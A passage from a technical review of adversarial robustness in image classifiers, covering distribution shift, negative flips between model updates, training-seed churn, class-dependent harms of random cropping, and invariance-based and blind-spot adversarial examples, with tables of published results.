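Across all the CIFAR-10 models trained against changes of up to 8/255, robust accuracy fell on average by 18 points under distribution shift, by 30 points in fog and by 32 points under contrast changes. Fog and contrast changes, which also hurt robust networks when there is no attack, are among the most damaging corruptions under attack.

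The 2023 network beats the one-step network by 27.4 points under the familiar attack, but by only 19.1 points on shifted images and 11.0 points under unfamiliar attacks. The first figure comes from the benchmark people usually quote, and it overstates the newer network's advantage in the other two conditions.

For most image shifts, networks' robust accuracy on shifted images rose almost linearly with their robust accuracy on ordinary images. Li, Wang and colleagues extended each line to a hypothetical network with perfect robustness on ordinary images. Its robust accuracy under image shifts would be about 66% on CIFAR-10 and 43% on ImageNet. For fog on ImageNet, a gain of ten points on ordinary images adds only about one point on foggy ones. These figures extrapolate far beyond any existing network and assume that future methods resemble present ones, so they are better read as a description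 of current methods than as a limit on future ones.

Some networks fell far from the trend line. One scored about average on ordinary images but lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with a typical loss of 9. The HE network ranked 70th against the familiar attack but third overall when shifts and unfamiliar attacks were included, because it scored 46.2% against the unfamiliar attacks. On CIFAR-10, robustness to the familiar attack barely predicted robustness to two of the unfamiliar ones. Someone choosing a network by its RobustBench score could easily miss the one that handles unfamiliar attacks best.

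CARD-Deck was the top entry on RobustBench's separate leaderboard for corruptions, yet an attacker could make it misclassify practically every image. It misclassifies few corrupted images, but nearly all corrupted images are close to an input it gets wrong. Training only against corruptions can evidently make errors rarer without moving them far from the images, much as we would expect from the half-space relation.

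Most remedies that Li, Wang and colleagues examined raised robustness under shift little beyond what a network's ordinary robustness predicted. More elaborate augmentation raised robustness under both kinds of shift, but with one exception, the augmentations left networks less robust on shifted images than predicted. Extra training data, real or generated, improved both robustness under shift and robustness relative to the prediction.

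### Adversarial training on bird recordings

Adversarial training can also improve accuracy on unattacked inputs when conditions in use differ from those in training. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained networks on recordings made by pointing a microphone at a particular bird. They then tested the networks under a large natural shift, using recordings from fixed sensors in the field, with wind, other noise and several species calling at once.

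The score was class mean average precision, which measures how well a network ranks recordings that contain a species above those that don't, averaged over species so that one with few recordings counts as much as a common one. Adversarial training raised the mean score over seven test sets from 0.38 to 0.41 for a standard network and from 0.38 to 0.42 for one that compares sounds with learned examples. The networks trained without it already used the usual audio augmentations, so the gain was in addition to any from those.

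This is the reverse of the usual result on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The most likely reason is that the tests differ. CIFAR-10's test images come from the same source as its training images, so weak, fragile patterns still help there. A faint pattern in close-up recordings may be missing from recordings made in a forest, in which case a network loses nothing by not having relied on it. The method also perturbed the network's weights during training and penalized inconsistent predictions, so the altered recordings may not explain all of the improvement.

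The gains varied by location. The second network improved from 0.25 to 0.32 on the noisiest recordings but didn't improve on a set where ordinary training already scored 0.68. The standard network got slightly worse on one set, from 0.24 to 0.23. Gains tended to be larger where the shift was larger, with a rank correlation of 0.43 for the version of adversarial training that did best overall and 0.75 for a version that attacks the network's internal features. With only seven test sets, either correlation could be due to chance.

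## Comparing two models input by input

The benchmark results so far are averages, which can improve even when the new model gets some inputs wrong that the old model got right. Comparing the two models' answers on each test input shows how many errors the new model fixed and how many it introduced.

### Negative flips in ordinary updates

The negative-flip rate is the "broken" share of the test inputs in the identity for model updates:

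$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_i^{\text{old}} = y_i \ \text{and}\ \hat y_i^{\text{new}} \neq y_i\big]$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct label, $\hat y_i$ is a model's answer, and the bracket equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Some researchers, including Sheng and Lu, instead divide by the number of inputs the old model got right. If the old model is right on 80 of 100 inputs and the new one gets 4 of those 80 wrong, the rate is 4% by the first definition and 5% by the second. All figures below use the first definition.

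Yan and colleagues measured the rate for several updates of ImageNet classifiers. ResNet-18 is a fairly small network, and ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161 are larger. The last column follows from the identity.

| Update | Old error | New error | Broken | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 | 30.24% | 25.85% | 4.89% | 9.28% |
| ResNet-18 to DenseNet-161 | 30.24% | 22.86% | 4.03% | 11.41% |
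| Same design, twice the training images | 28.58% | 23.65% | 3.98% | 8.91% |
| ResNet-18 trained again | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.44% | 6.39% |

Switching to ResNet-50 lowered the error rate by 4.4 points, but 4.9% of the images went from correctly to incorrectly classified. Yan and colleagues found that the rate of such flips was often of the same order of magnitude as the gain in accuracy. Even replacing AlexNet, a much older and weaker network, with the large ResNet-152 caused about 3% of the images to flip from right to wrong.

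A more accurate model makes fewer errors, so it has fewer chances to get wrong an input that the old model got right. To adjust for this, Yan and colleagues divide the flip rate by the rate expected if the two models' errors were independent, which is the old model's accuracy times the new model's error rate. For the ResNet-50 update, the expected rate is 69.76% × 25.85%, or about 18%. The actual rate was 27% of this, so the two networks mostly fail on the same images. A group of networks tended to be uncertain about the images that flipped, but uncertainty alone did not clearly separate them from the rest.

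### Training a new model not to break things

Distillation trains a network to copy another network's outputs. Copying an old model everywhere would preserve its mistakes too, so Yan and colleagues developed focal distillation, which puts more weight on the examples that the old model gets right. It adds a penalty to the usual loss for each training example:

$$\big(\alpha + \beta\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{old model is right}]\big)\times \text{distance between the two models' outputs}$$

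With α = 1 and β = 5, flips between two trainings of ResNet-18 fell from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the new model's error rate rose from 30.29% to 30.47%. In the update to ResNet-50, flips fell from 4.89% to 2.92%, and the new model's error rate rose from 25.85% to 26.53%. The method therefore reduced new errors but also lost part of the improvement. Setting α to zero, so that the new model copied the old one only on inputs the old one got right, worked much less well.

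Ensembles did even better. Yan and colleagues averaged the outputs of 16 ResNet-18 networks and compared two such ensembles that shared only their design and training data. Only 1.70% of images flipped from one to the other. Flips kept falling as they added networks, even after accuracy had levelled off. This suggests that many flips come from chance differences between training runs, which averaging removes. But running 16 networks for every answer usually takes too much compute.

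Flips are harder to avoid when the new model also has to learn new classes. When Yan and colleagues doubled the number of classes from 500 to 1,000, 8.05% of the images from the original classes went from right to wrong, and focal distillation lowered this only to about 7%. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) addresses this case by protecting the margins between the scores of the old classes and those of competing classes, and notes that this can leave the network undertrained on the new classes. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) avoids retraining. Its method only lets the model decline to answer, with a threshold chosen to limit how many correct answers it withholds.

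### Flips in robustness

The most harmful alteration of an image differs from one model to another, so to measure flips under attack, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues run the attack separately against each model in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*. An image is a robust negative flip if the attack finds no alteration that fools the old model but finds one that fools the new model. Reusing the alterations found against the old model would miss those that fool only the new one.

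These flips probably include a few images on which the old model was already vulnerable but the search failed to find a successful attack. The team used one strong attack, AutoPGD with 50 steps, rather than the whole AutoAttack ensemble.

One study took seven robust CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench and attacked each on 2,000 test images with changes of up to 8/255. It treated every ordered pair of networks as an update, with the second network replacing the first. When the new network was more robust overall, it still lost robustness on roughly 2% to 6% of the images. Every update also caused negative flips on unmodified images, meaning the new network misclassified some that the old one had classified correctly.

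In one update, from the third to the fifth network in order of robustness, the robust error fell from 41.55% to 40.65%, or from 831 vulnerable images to 813 out of 2,000. But 126 images (6.30%) became vulnerable, so the update must have fixed 144 (7.20%). The net gain of 18 images is small enough to be luck. If each of the 270 changed images had been equally likely to go either way, the difference would have had a standard deviation of about 16. The update clearly changed which images the network fails on, but it may not have made the network more robust.

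Larger improvements seem to break fewer images for each one they fix. Going from the least to the most robust of the seven networks lowered the robust error from 44.15% to 36.70%. It fixed 10.70% of the images and broke 3.25%, so it fixed more than three times as many as it broke.

### A penalty against robust flips

Angioni and colleagues also tried to train the flips away. Their method, robustness-congruent adversarial training (RCAT), starts from the new network and trains it further on attacked images. The loss has three parts:

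- the usual loss for a wrong answer
- a penalty for departing from the new network's original outputs
- a penalty for departing from the old network's outputs on attacked images that the old network gets right

They compared RCAT with focal distillation on ten updates. In each update, the new network was more accurate and more robust than the old one, but simply switching to it caused robust flips on at least 3% of images. The table gives the average changes, in percentage points, relative to simply switching. Negative numbers are improvements.

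| Method | Ordinary error | Ordinary flips | Robust error | Robust flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focal distillation | −4.62 | −1.58 | +15.14 | +11.05 |
| Focal distillation on attacked images | −2.59 | −1.12 | +4.38 | +2.16 |
| RCAT | −1.62 | −1.00 | +0.29 | −0.18 |

RCAT reduced robust flips from an average of 4.93% of images to 4.75%, a difference of fewer than 4 images in 2,000. In the update with 126 newly vulnerable images, it kept 6 of them from becoming vulnerable. In three of the ten updates, it caused more robust flips than switching directly to the new network. It reduced ordinary flips more than robust ones and, unlike the other methods, kept nearly all of the new network's robustness.

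Ordinary focal distillation was the best of the three at preventing flips on unaltered images but by far the worst under attack. In one update, it raised the robust error from 40.65% to 84.05%. A developer who tracked only those flips would have chosen it and moved much of the failure region to attacked images, which those tests don't cover.

Angioni and colleagues prove that a constraint against flips does not make training approach the best permitted model more slowly as the training set grows. The proof does not show how many flips will remain with a training set of realistic size, and in their experiments most remained.

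### How many flips come from retraining alone?

The seven networks differ in architecture, training data and training method, and any of these could cause flips, so these robust flips can't be attributed to robust training alone. Because all seven networks are robust, the comparison does not show what happens when a developer replaces an ordinary network with a robust one.

Chance is another possible cause. Training usually starts from random parameters and presents the examples in random order, and both depend on a number called the random seed. In the last row of the ImageNet table, Yan and colleagues changed only the training run, and the second network broke 6.44% of the images, more than the update to ResNet-50 did.

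Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues measured this effect on CIFAR-10 in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021). They trained the same network five times, each time to about 91.7% accuracy, and found that two runs typically gave different answers on about 8% of test images, a disagreement they call churn. Churn includes images that both networks get wrong in different ways, so the negative-flip rate between two equally accurate networks is at most half the churn, or about 4% here.

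Fixing the starting parameters reduced churn to just under 6%. Also fixing the order and augmentation of the examples reduced churn to zero on ordinary processors, but only to 3.7% on graphics processors, which do not always carry out the same calculation in the same way. The parameters of two supposedly identical runs diverged within 100 training steps. A developer who retrains a classifier without changing anything should therefore expect some new errors.

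Training on a new sample of data adds more variation. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) found that ensembles of networks trained on the same data did not consistently reduce disagreement between models trained on different samples. Bagging, which trains each ensemble member on its own random resample of the data, reduced this disagreement on every data split tested.

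Robustness can depend on the seed even more than accuracy does. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds. The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points. Le and Cao then tested each network on 100 test images, using a verification program to try to prove that changing an image's pixels by up to 0.007 each (on a scale from 0 to 1) would not alter the network's answer. The proof succeeded for 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between networks. On pictures of frost on Mars, the standard deviation was 11.8 points.

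Differences this large between totals imply many flips between individual seeds, at least in what the program can prove. But these networks had ordinary training, which does nothing to control robustness, and a failed proof doesn't mean a harmful change exists. Adversarially trained networks may vary much less. Even networks with the same overall robustness can have different weak spots. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) attacked several networks that differed only in their starting parameters and were about equally accurate and robust. The directions of the harmful changes found by the same attack varied widely between networks.

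Angioni and colleagues did not retrain their networks with new seeds, so their study has no baseline of this kind, but adjusting for independent errors allows a rough comparison with retraining ResNet-18 on ImageNet. The update with 6.30% robust flips broke 27% as many images as it would have if the old and new models' errors were independent. For the retrained ResNet-18, the corresponding figure was 30%. The two tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but most of the robust flips may well have come from chance rather than from anything about the newer networks.

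A better design trains many copies of each model. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021) used this design to test whether larger language models fail on any inputs that smaller ones get right. The experiment used ten pretraining runs with different seeds and adapted each resulting model to the task five times. The repeated runs helped separate inputs that larger models handle worse from inputs where the results differ by chance, and the larger models were not better on every input. The same design could show which images adversarial training reliably causes a network to misclassify, though training dozens of robust networks would take a lot of compute.

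A new error affects users the same way whether or not it came from the random seed. The cause matters when choosing a training method, because averaging networks can remove errors that arise by chance but not those the method causes every time.

### What random cropping does to each class

Studies of augmentation have come closer to this design by training models repeatedly and looking for classes that consistently lose accuracy. They mostly examine random cropping, which cuts out a random part of each training image, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges that part to full size.

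Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, trained five copies of ResNet-18 on ImageNet with random cropping and five without augmentation. Cropping raised average accuracy from 63.49% to 70.05%. They then compared each network trained with cropping to each trained without it. On average, cropping lowered accuracy on 12.3% of the 1,000 classes.

Much of that 12.3% is probably noise, because each class has only 50 test images, so a single image changes its accuracy by 2 points. Only 17 classes lost accuracy in more than 70% of the 25 comparisons, but some of these losses were large. "Cassette player" lost 22 points on average and "maillot", a kind of swimsuit, lost 21.2, and both lost accuracy in every comparison.

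Chance has a much larger effect on which individual images an augmentation fixes. Bouchacourt and colleagues listed the images that various milder augmentations fixed and measured how much the lists overlapped between training runs, on a scale from 0 (no images in common) to 1 (identical lists). The overlap was only 0.24 to 0.29 for the same augmentation, and almost as high, 0.22 to 0.24, for two different augmentations. An augmentation can therefore fix a similar number of errors in each run, even though many of the images it fixes change from run to run.

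*The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun, 2022) reduced the noise further by averaging over 20 runs of ResNet-50. As cropping got stronger, accuracy fell from 68% to 46% on "barn spider" and from 62% to 40% on "academic gown", while average accuracy over all classes rose. The identity implies that at least 22 of every 100 barn spider images went from correctly to incorrectly labeled.

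For each class, they also tested whether the data were consistent with cropping having raised accuracy. They could reject this for 4.5% of classes with 95% confidence and for 2.6% with 99% confidence. The stricter result is more convincing because testing 1,000 classes at 99% should produce at most about ten false alarms, and 26 classes were flagged. At most a few dozen classes therefore show a clear loss, far fewer than the 12.3% from single comparisons.

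The effect depends on the network and is not limited to augmentation. At 95% confidence, the test flagged 1.0% of classes for a vision transformer and 0.1% for ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional design. Weight decay, a common technique that penalises large parameters without altering the images, did worse than cropping, with 30.3% of classes flagged for ResNet-50.

The harm can also carry over to a new task. Balestriero and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet, kept their features fixed, and trained a final layer to recognise the 10,000 species in iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. Accuracy on one species was 70% when the ImageNet training had not used cropping and 30% when it had. A developer who downloads a trained network would not see this loss in its average ImageNet accuracy.

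One explanation is that some classes remain recognisable under heavier cropping than others. Balestriero and colleagues found that networks could still recognise some classes from 8% of an image, while for others accuracy began to fall at about 50%. *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation* (Angelakis and Rass, 2024) reports the same pattern in smaller pictures. In Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, accuracy on sandals was highest, at 99.4%, when cropping removed 36% of the height and width. Accuracy on coats began to drop from 86% when cropping removed only 10%, and was near zero at 43%. A Swin vision transformer was less sensitive to cropping than the convolutional networks tested.

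When Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping images from the classes that suffer, accuracy on those classes fell just as much as before, so this explanation is incomplete.

### Ambiguous labels and overlapping classes

Some of the measured loss in accuracy was an artifact of ImageNet's labels. ImageNet gives each picture a single label, although many pictures show several objects and some classes are nearly identical, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) therefore rescored the networks with newer labels that human annotators had checked, and accepted any label that fitted the picture.

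Strong cropping lowered average accuracy on the 50 classes that suffered most by 5% with the original labels, but by only 1% with the new ones. The new labels also reduced the number of classes that lost more than 4 points from 83 to 37, and none lost more than 11 points. On "barn spider", the best-known example, the strongest cropping gave the highest accuracy. "Maillot" is also ambiguous, since ImageNet has another class called "maillot, tank suit". The original labels therefore made the failure region seem to move more than it did.

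The 37 remaining classes still need an explanation, and Kirichenko and colleagues looked at what the networks mistook them for. Among the confusions on the most affected classes:

- about 53% were between similar kinds of object, such as a frying pan and a wok
- 21% were between things that often appear together, such as an academic gown and a mortarboard
- 16% were between practically identical classes
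- 10% were between unrelated things, such as a bath towel and a pillow

Their explanation is that cropping makes the training images of different classes overlap. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel but keep the label "car". After training on enough of these crops, the network labels pictures of wheels "car". The wheel class loses accuracy because the car images are cropped, which is why leaving the wheel images uncropped didn't help.

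Classes with fewer training images seem more likely to be affected. Of the 104 ImageNet classes with fewer training images than the rest, 21% were among the most affected, compared with at most 10% of all ImageNet classes. When two classes overlap after cropping, the network may learn to favour the one with more training images.

The remedy follows from the explanation. Kirichenko and colleagues reduced cropping for the classes whose names the network had begun to give wrongly to other images, such as "car". For each of these classes, they chose the strength that gave the fewest errors in total, counting both images of the class that the network missed and other images that it wrongly put there. These are the results with the original labels:

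| Cropping | All classes | 50 most affected | Other 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class | 76.79% | 53.93% | 77.99% |
| Mild for every class | 74.65% | 59.11% | 75.47% |
| None for the classes that suffer | 76.11% | 43.02% | 77.85% |
| Reduced for 50 classes that attract wrong answers | 76.68% | 56.34% | 77.75% |

The targeted version recovered a little under half of the accuracy that the 50 affected classes would have had with mild cropping, and average accuracy across all classes hardly changed. The gain may be slightly overstated, because the team appears to have chosen the strengths using the same validation images it reports results on. Accuracy on the other 950 classes fell by about a quarter of a point, so the remedy must have introduced some new errors.

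## Searches for new kinds of error in robustly trained models

A fixed test set can reveal errors only on inputs that somebody thought to include. Several teams have therefore searched robust image classifiers for errors that the training did not target. They usually find some, but these errors may have existed before the robust training. Checking this requires running the same inputs through an undefended (ordinarily trained) network, which not every team did.

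### Images whose correct label changes

Adversarial training teaches a network something false wherever the correct label changes within the training limit.

Suppose each input consists of two numbers, and the correct label is "yes" when the first is above zero, whatever the second is. In all the collected data, the first number is 1 for "yes" examples and −2.1 for "no" examples. A classifier trained to keep its answer constant within a distance of 1.5 of each training example must answer "yes" where the first number is between −0.5 and 1 and "no" where it is between −2.1 and −0.6. These ranges don't overlap, so the classifier can score 100% on the test set, with or without an attack. But it is wrong on every input whose first number is between −0.5 and 0.

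A radius of 0.9 would not force this error, but the classifier could then wrongly change its answer when the irrelevant second number moves by 1. No single radius prevents both errors, because distance doesn't reflect what the label depends on. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) prove in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that constructing a distance that does is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

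An invariance-based adversarial example is an input altered so that its correct label changes but the model's answer does not. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues searched for such examples in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They used MNIST, the one dataset on which networks resisted large changes. Their program took a digit, such as an 8, and shifted, rotated and resized training images of other digits until it found a close match, such as a 3. It then altered the 8 to resemble the 3. One version changed as few pixels as possible, typically 25 of the 784. Another could change every pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

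Forty people then labelled the results. The sparse changes altered the label that people gave to 55 of 100 digits, and the changes of up to 0.3 altered it for 21. Tramèr and colleagues, a team with the same five members, later added changes of up to 0.4, which altered it for 37. They report how often six networks agreed with people on the relabelled images:

| Network | Accuracy under ordinary attack, up to 0.3 | Agreement with people, up to 0.3 (21 images) | Up to 0.4 (37 images) | Sparse changes (55 images) |
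|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% | 51% | 80% |
| Adversarial training, limit on total length | 1% | 5% | 19% | 27% |
| ABS, a generative classifier | 8% | 14% | 18% | 58% |
| Defence against sparse changes | 8% | 19% | 27% | 38% |
| Binary-ABS, with pixels rounded to black or white | 77% | 0% | 8% | 47% |
| Adversarial training, up to 0.3 per pixel | 92% | 0% | 16% | 56% |

Every robust network agreed with people less often than the undefended one. Rounding pixels can cause this. If a faint grey stroke turns a 1 into a 4, rounding deletes the stroke, and the network receives the original 1.

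The adversarially trained network in the last row was wrong on all 21 images with changes of up to 0.3, but the undefended network was already wrong on 14 of them, so 7 of the errors were new.

The result also depends on the choice of undefended network. The undefended network in the first paper agreed with people on only 54% of the sparse changes and on none of the changes of up to 0.3. The robust networks scored the same on the sparse changes in both papers, so the network in the last row, at 56%, looks slightly better than the undefended network in the first paper and much worse than the one in the second.

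Comparing networks of the same design gives a clearer answer. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks of one design against pixel changes up to a set limit, which ranged from 0 to 0.4, and found that agreement with people fell as the limit rose. The training did harm at larger changes than it protected against. The network trained with a limit of 0.2 had only 6% accuracy under an ordinary attack of 0.3, but it did worse than the undefended network on invariance-based examples with changes of 0.3 or more.

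Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, tested the same network before and after adversarial training, using 100 digits that Tramèr and colleagues had altered by hand. The network's agreement with people on these digits fell from 80.0% to 57.9%, so at least 22 in every 100 were new errors. Its accuracy under an ordinary attack rose from 0% to 88.9%. Together, these results are good evidence that the failure region moved, at least on MNIST with a perturbation limit of 0.3.

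### Guarantees, remedies and larger images

A proof of robustness does not prevent these errors. Tramèr and colleagues tested a certified network that was provably right on 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. On their 100 automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on 63%. On 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the original label still applies after the change. They report no results for an undefended network on either set, so the errors can't be attributed to the certified training.

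Such a network can do well on the test set because MNIST contains features that are predictive and hard to change but only loosely related to what a digit is. For example, an 8 tends to have a particular number of bright pixels, and that number still helps identify it after changes of 0.4. Augmentation can make such features less useful. When Tramèr and colleagues shifted and rotated the digits during adversarial training, the networks' labels matched people's more often, though networks trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended network.

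Rauter and colleagues trained on the errors themselves, using 500 altered digits that ten people had relabelled. Adding these digits after adversarial training cut accuracy under ordinary attack from 88.9% to 52.1%. Training on both kinds of attack at once worked better, with 79.0% accuracy under ordinary attack and 71.0% agreement with people, though the undefended network had 80.0% agreement. Training the undefended network with the labels that the program had assigned, instead of people's labels, cut its accuracy on unaltered digits from 99.9% to 7.9%.

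The problem has begun to appear on CIFAR-10 too, although the usual limit there, 8/255, is only about a tenth of 0.3. To score 100% on the invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues found, a network would have to keep answering "horse" for pictures in which people see another animal. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) also reports that an adversarially trained network seemed to require more meaningful changes before it made an error. For instance, boats that it classified as cars had acquired parts that looked like wheels.

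There is also evidence in favour of robust training when the search has no distance limit. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and adjusted it until a network assigned it to a chosen class with a probability above 0.9. They repeated this many times and estimated how many independent directions the resulting images varied in, using the participation ratio

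$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where the $\lambda_j$ are the variances along the principal directions. If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, d is 10.

For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, d was about 3,060 out of 3,072, so almost any image was close to one that the network would confidently call a cat. For real photographs of a class, d was about 10. Across 18 networks, d fell as robust accuracy rose, to about 250 for the most robust. Most of the generated images still looked like noise, but a few from the most robust networks were recognisable horses, dogs and deer.

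These errors existed before robust training, which seems to have removed many of them. But the fixed threshold of 0.9 exaggerates the improvement. When robust networks classify a photograph correctly, they typically give the correct label a probability of only 60–70%, against 95% or more for ordinary networks, so the threshold selects a more extreme set of images for a robust network. Many of these images are also outside the failure region as defined here, because pure noise has no correct label.

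### Robustness far from the training data

Adversarial training searches for harmful changes only around training images, so one would expect it to protect unusual inputs less. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, tested this by measuring how far each test image was from the training set:

$$D(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \big\| h(x) - h(x_{(i)}) \big\|_2$$

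Here h(x) is a list of features that a neural network computes from image x, and $x_{(i)}$ is the i-th nearest training image by those features. The experiments used k = 5, but values up to 1,000 gave similar results.

On CIFAR-10, an attack succeeded on 37.9% of the test images that an adversarially trained network classified correctly. The success rate rose steadily with an image's distance from the training set. This trend held whether distance was measured using features from a robust or an ordinary network, and it also appeared on German traffic signs.

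An undefended CIFAR-10 network fails under attack on practically every image, whether close to the training data or far from it. The errors on distant images therefore probably existed before adversarial training, which fixed fewer of them than of the errors on closer images. Robust accuracy averaged over the test set probably overstates the protection on rare images unlike those in training.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for a simple way to move images into such "blind spots". They lowered the contrast of MNIST digits slightly and in some cases also brightened them. The adversarially trained network classified the new digits as accurately as before but lost its robustness. The attack limits in the table below are reduced in proportion to the contrast to keep the test fair to the network. The last column, calculated from the other settings, shows how bright an attacker could make the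 black background.

| Contrast | Added brightness | Accuracy, no attack | Attack limit | Attack success | Brightest possible background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 98.2% | 0.30 | 9.70% | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0 | 98.3% | 0.27 | 15.20% | 0.32 |
| 80% | 0 | 98.4% | 0.24 | 52.30% | 0.34 |
| 70% | 0 | 98.4% | 0.21 | 82.45% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 98.5% | 0.27 | 82.50% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.10 | 98.5% | 0.24 | 95.45% | 0.44 |
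| 70% | 0.15 | 98.1% | 0.21 | 99.95% | 0.51 |

A certified network showed a similar drop in robustness. With 90% contrast and an added brightness of 0.05, the attack success rate rose from 2.15% to 80.7%, while accuracy without an attack went from 97.5% to 97.4%. Measuring only accuracy without an attack would have missed the drop in both cases.

It is less clear that distance from the training data explains the MNIST result, because by Zhang and colleagues' measure the altered digits were hardly any farther from the training set than the originals. The last column of the table suggests a simpler explanation. Attack success rises with the brightest possible background, most steeply just above 0.30, the limit used in training. The network may have learned to treat any pixel value up to about 0.3 as black, so even a smaller attack can cross that cut-off when the background is already slightly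 grey.

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, altered whole datasets and trained new networks on them, so the test images always came from the same distribution as the training images. Pushing CIFAR-10's pixel values towards the extremes raised robust accuracy from 43.2% to as much as 79.7%, and pulling them towards mid-grey lowered it to 33.0%. Networks trained in the ordinary way were almost equally accurate on all versions. Contrast therefore affects robustness even when the training and test images have the same contrast, partly because a fixed pixel change is larger relative to the differences between pixels in a low-contrast image.

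The evidence on larger shifts also conflicts. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, trained robust networks on several kinds of image and tested them on a kind not used in training. Some robustness carried over, but the amount did not correlate well with how similar the new images looked to the training images. Their measure compares whole collections, so it could miss a trend among individual images, such as the trend on CIFAR-10.

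Zhang and colleagues don't report attack rates for an undefended network on the altered digits. But Tramèr and colleagues' undefended network scored 0% under an attack of 0.3 on ordinary digits, and it would probably do no better on low-contrast ones. Adversarial training most likely removed these errors around ordinary digits and left them around the altered ones. In this experiment, the region of errors shrank by less than the test set suggested, but there is no sign that it moved.

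### Attacks that training left out

Attackers can alter images in ways other than small pixel changes. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) examined how well training against one kind of attack protects against others. This training protected against some attacks better than others, and training against elastic deformation, which stretches parts of the image, sometimes made a network more vulnerable to other attacks. The results also depended on the size of the attack, so testing at only one size can be misleading.

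*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that, in a simple classification task, robustness to one attack implies vulnerability to the other for some pairs of attacks. In its experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, training one network against several attacks at once usually led to 5–10% additional error compared with training a separate network for each.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) describes several ways to combine attacks in training. A developer can run every attack on each example and train on the most harmful result, or train on all the results and average the loss. The paper's own method merges the attacks into a single search that tries every kind of change at each step.

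*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) compares some of these choices. Its attacks include small pixel changes, warping and recolouring, and the last column gives the share of images on which every attack tested failed:

| Training | No attack | Pixel changes | Warping | Recolouring | Every attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes only | 85.93% | 51.44% | 14.87% | 62.48% | 11.90% |
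| Pixel changes, with added regularization | 83.18% | 51.49% | 34.78% | 58.15% | 29.87% |
| Pixel changes, then warping only | 80.39% | 31.14% | 55.88% | 59.13% | 28.67% |
| Both, averaged | 86.44% | 30.05% | 54.40% | 46.71% | 26.75% |
| Both, most harmful | 82.62% | 44.96% | 53.68% | 64.24% | 39.81% |

The network trained only on pixel changes resisted them on about half the images but resisted warping on only 15%. The comparison doesn't include an undefended network, but one would probably do no better against warping, so the training is unlikely to have introduced these errors.

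Attempts to fix the problem created new vulnerabilities. Further training on warping alone lowered accuracy under pixel changes from 51.44% to 31.14%, so at least 20 in every 100 images became vulnerable to pixel changes. Training on the more harmful of the two attacks more than tripled the share of images that resisted every attack, but still lowered accuracy under pixel changes by about 6.5 points. The regularized version, which adds a penalty during training, more than doubled accuracy under warping without using any warped images, though it lost some accuracy under recolouring.

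The choice of attacks matters as well as how they are combined, because training on some attacks can reduce robustness to others. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) found that training on Gabor noise (striped patterns) improved robustness to many other attacks. Training on JPEG compression reduced robustness to other changes the most, and training on a wood-like pattern also reduced it widely, especially against common corruptions. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reviews attempts to cover varied attacks and concludes that the gains are still limited. New training objectives improve only marginally on plain adversarial training, and larger models and ensembles need too much computation to be practical.

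## Studies of rare groups and rare classes

Performance on rare inputs depends heavily on how many examples the training set contains. Suppose a situation appears in 1 in 100,000 images from car cameras, such as a horse on a motorway. A million training images will contain about ten examples. If the developer adds 100 altered copies of each, the training set gains 1,000 more images of the same ten situations. The copies give the situation about a hundred times more weight in training, but if all ten horses are standing up, every copy will also show a standing horse.

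At a frequency of 1 in a million, the training set may contain no example at all. The probability of that is

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx e^{-1} \approx 37\%$$

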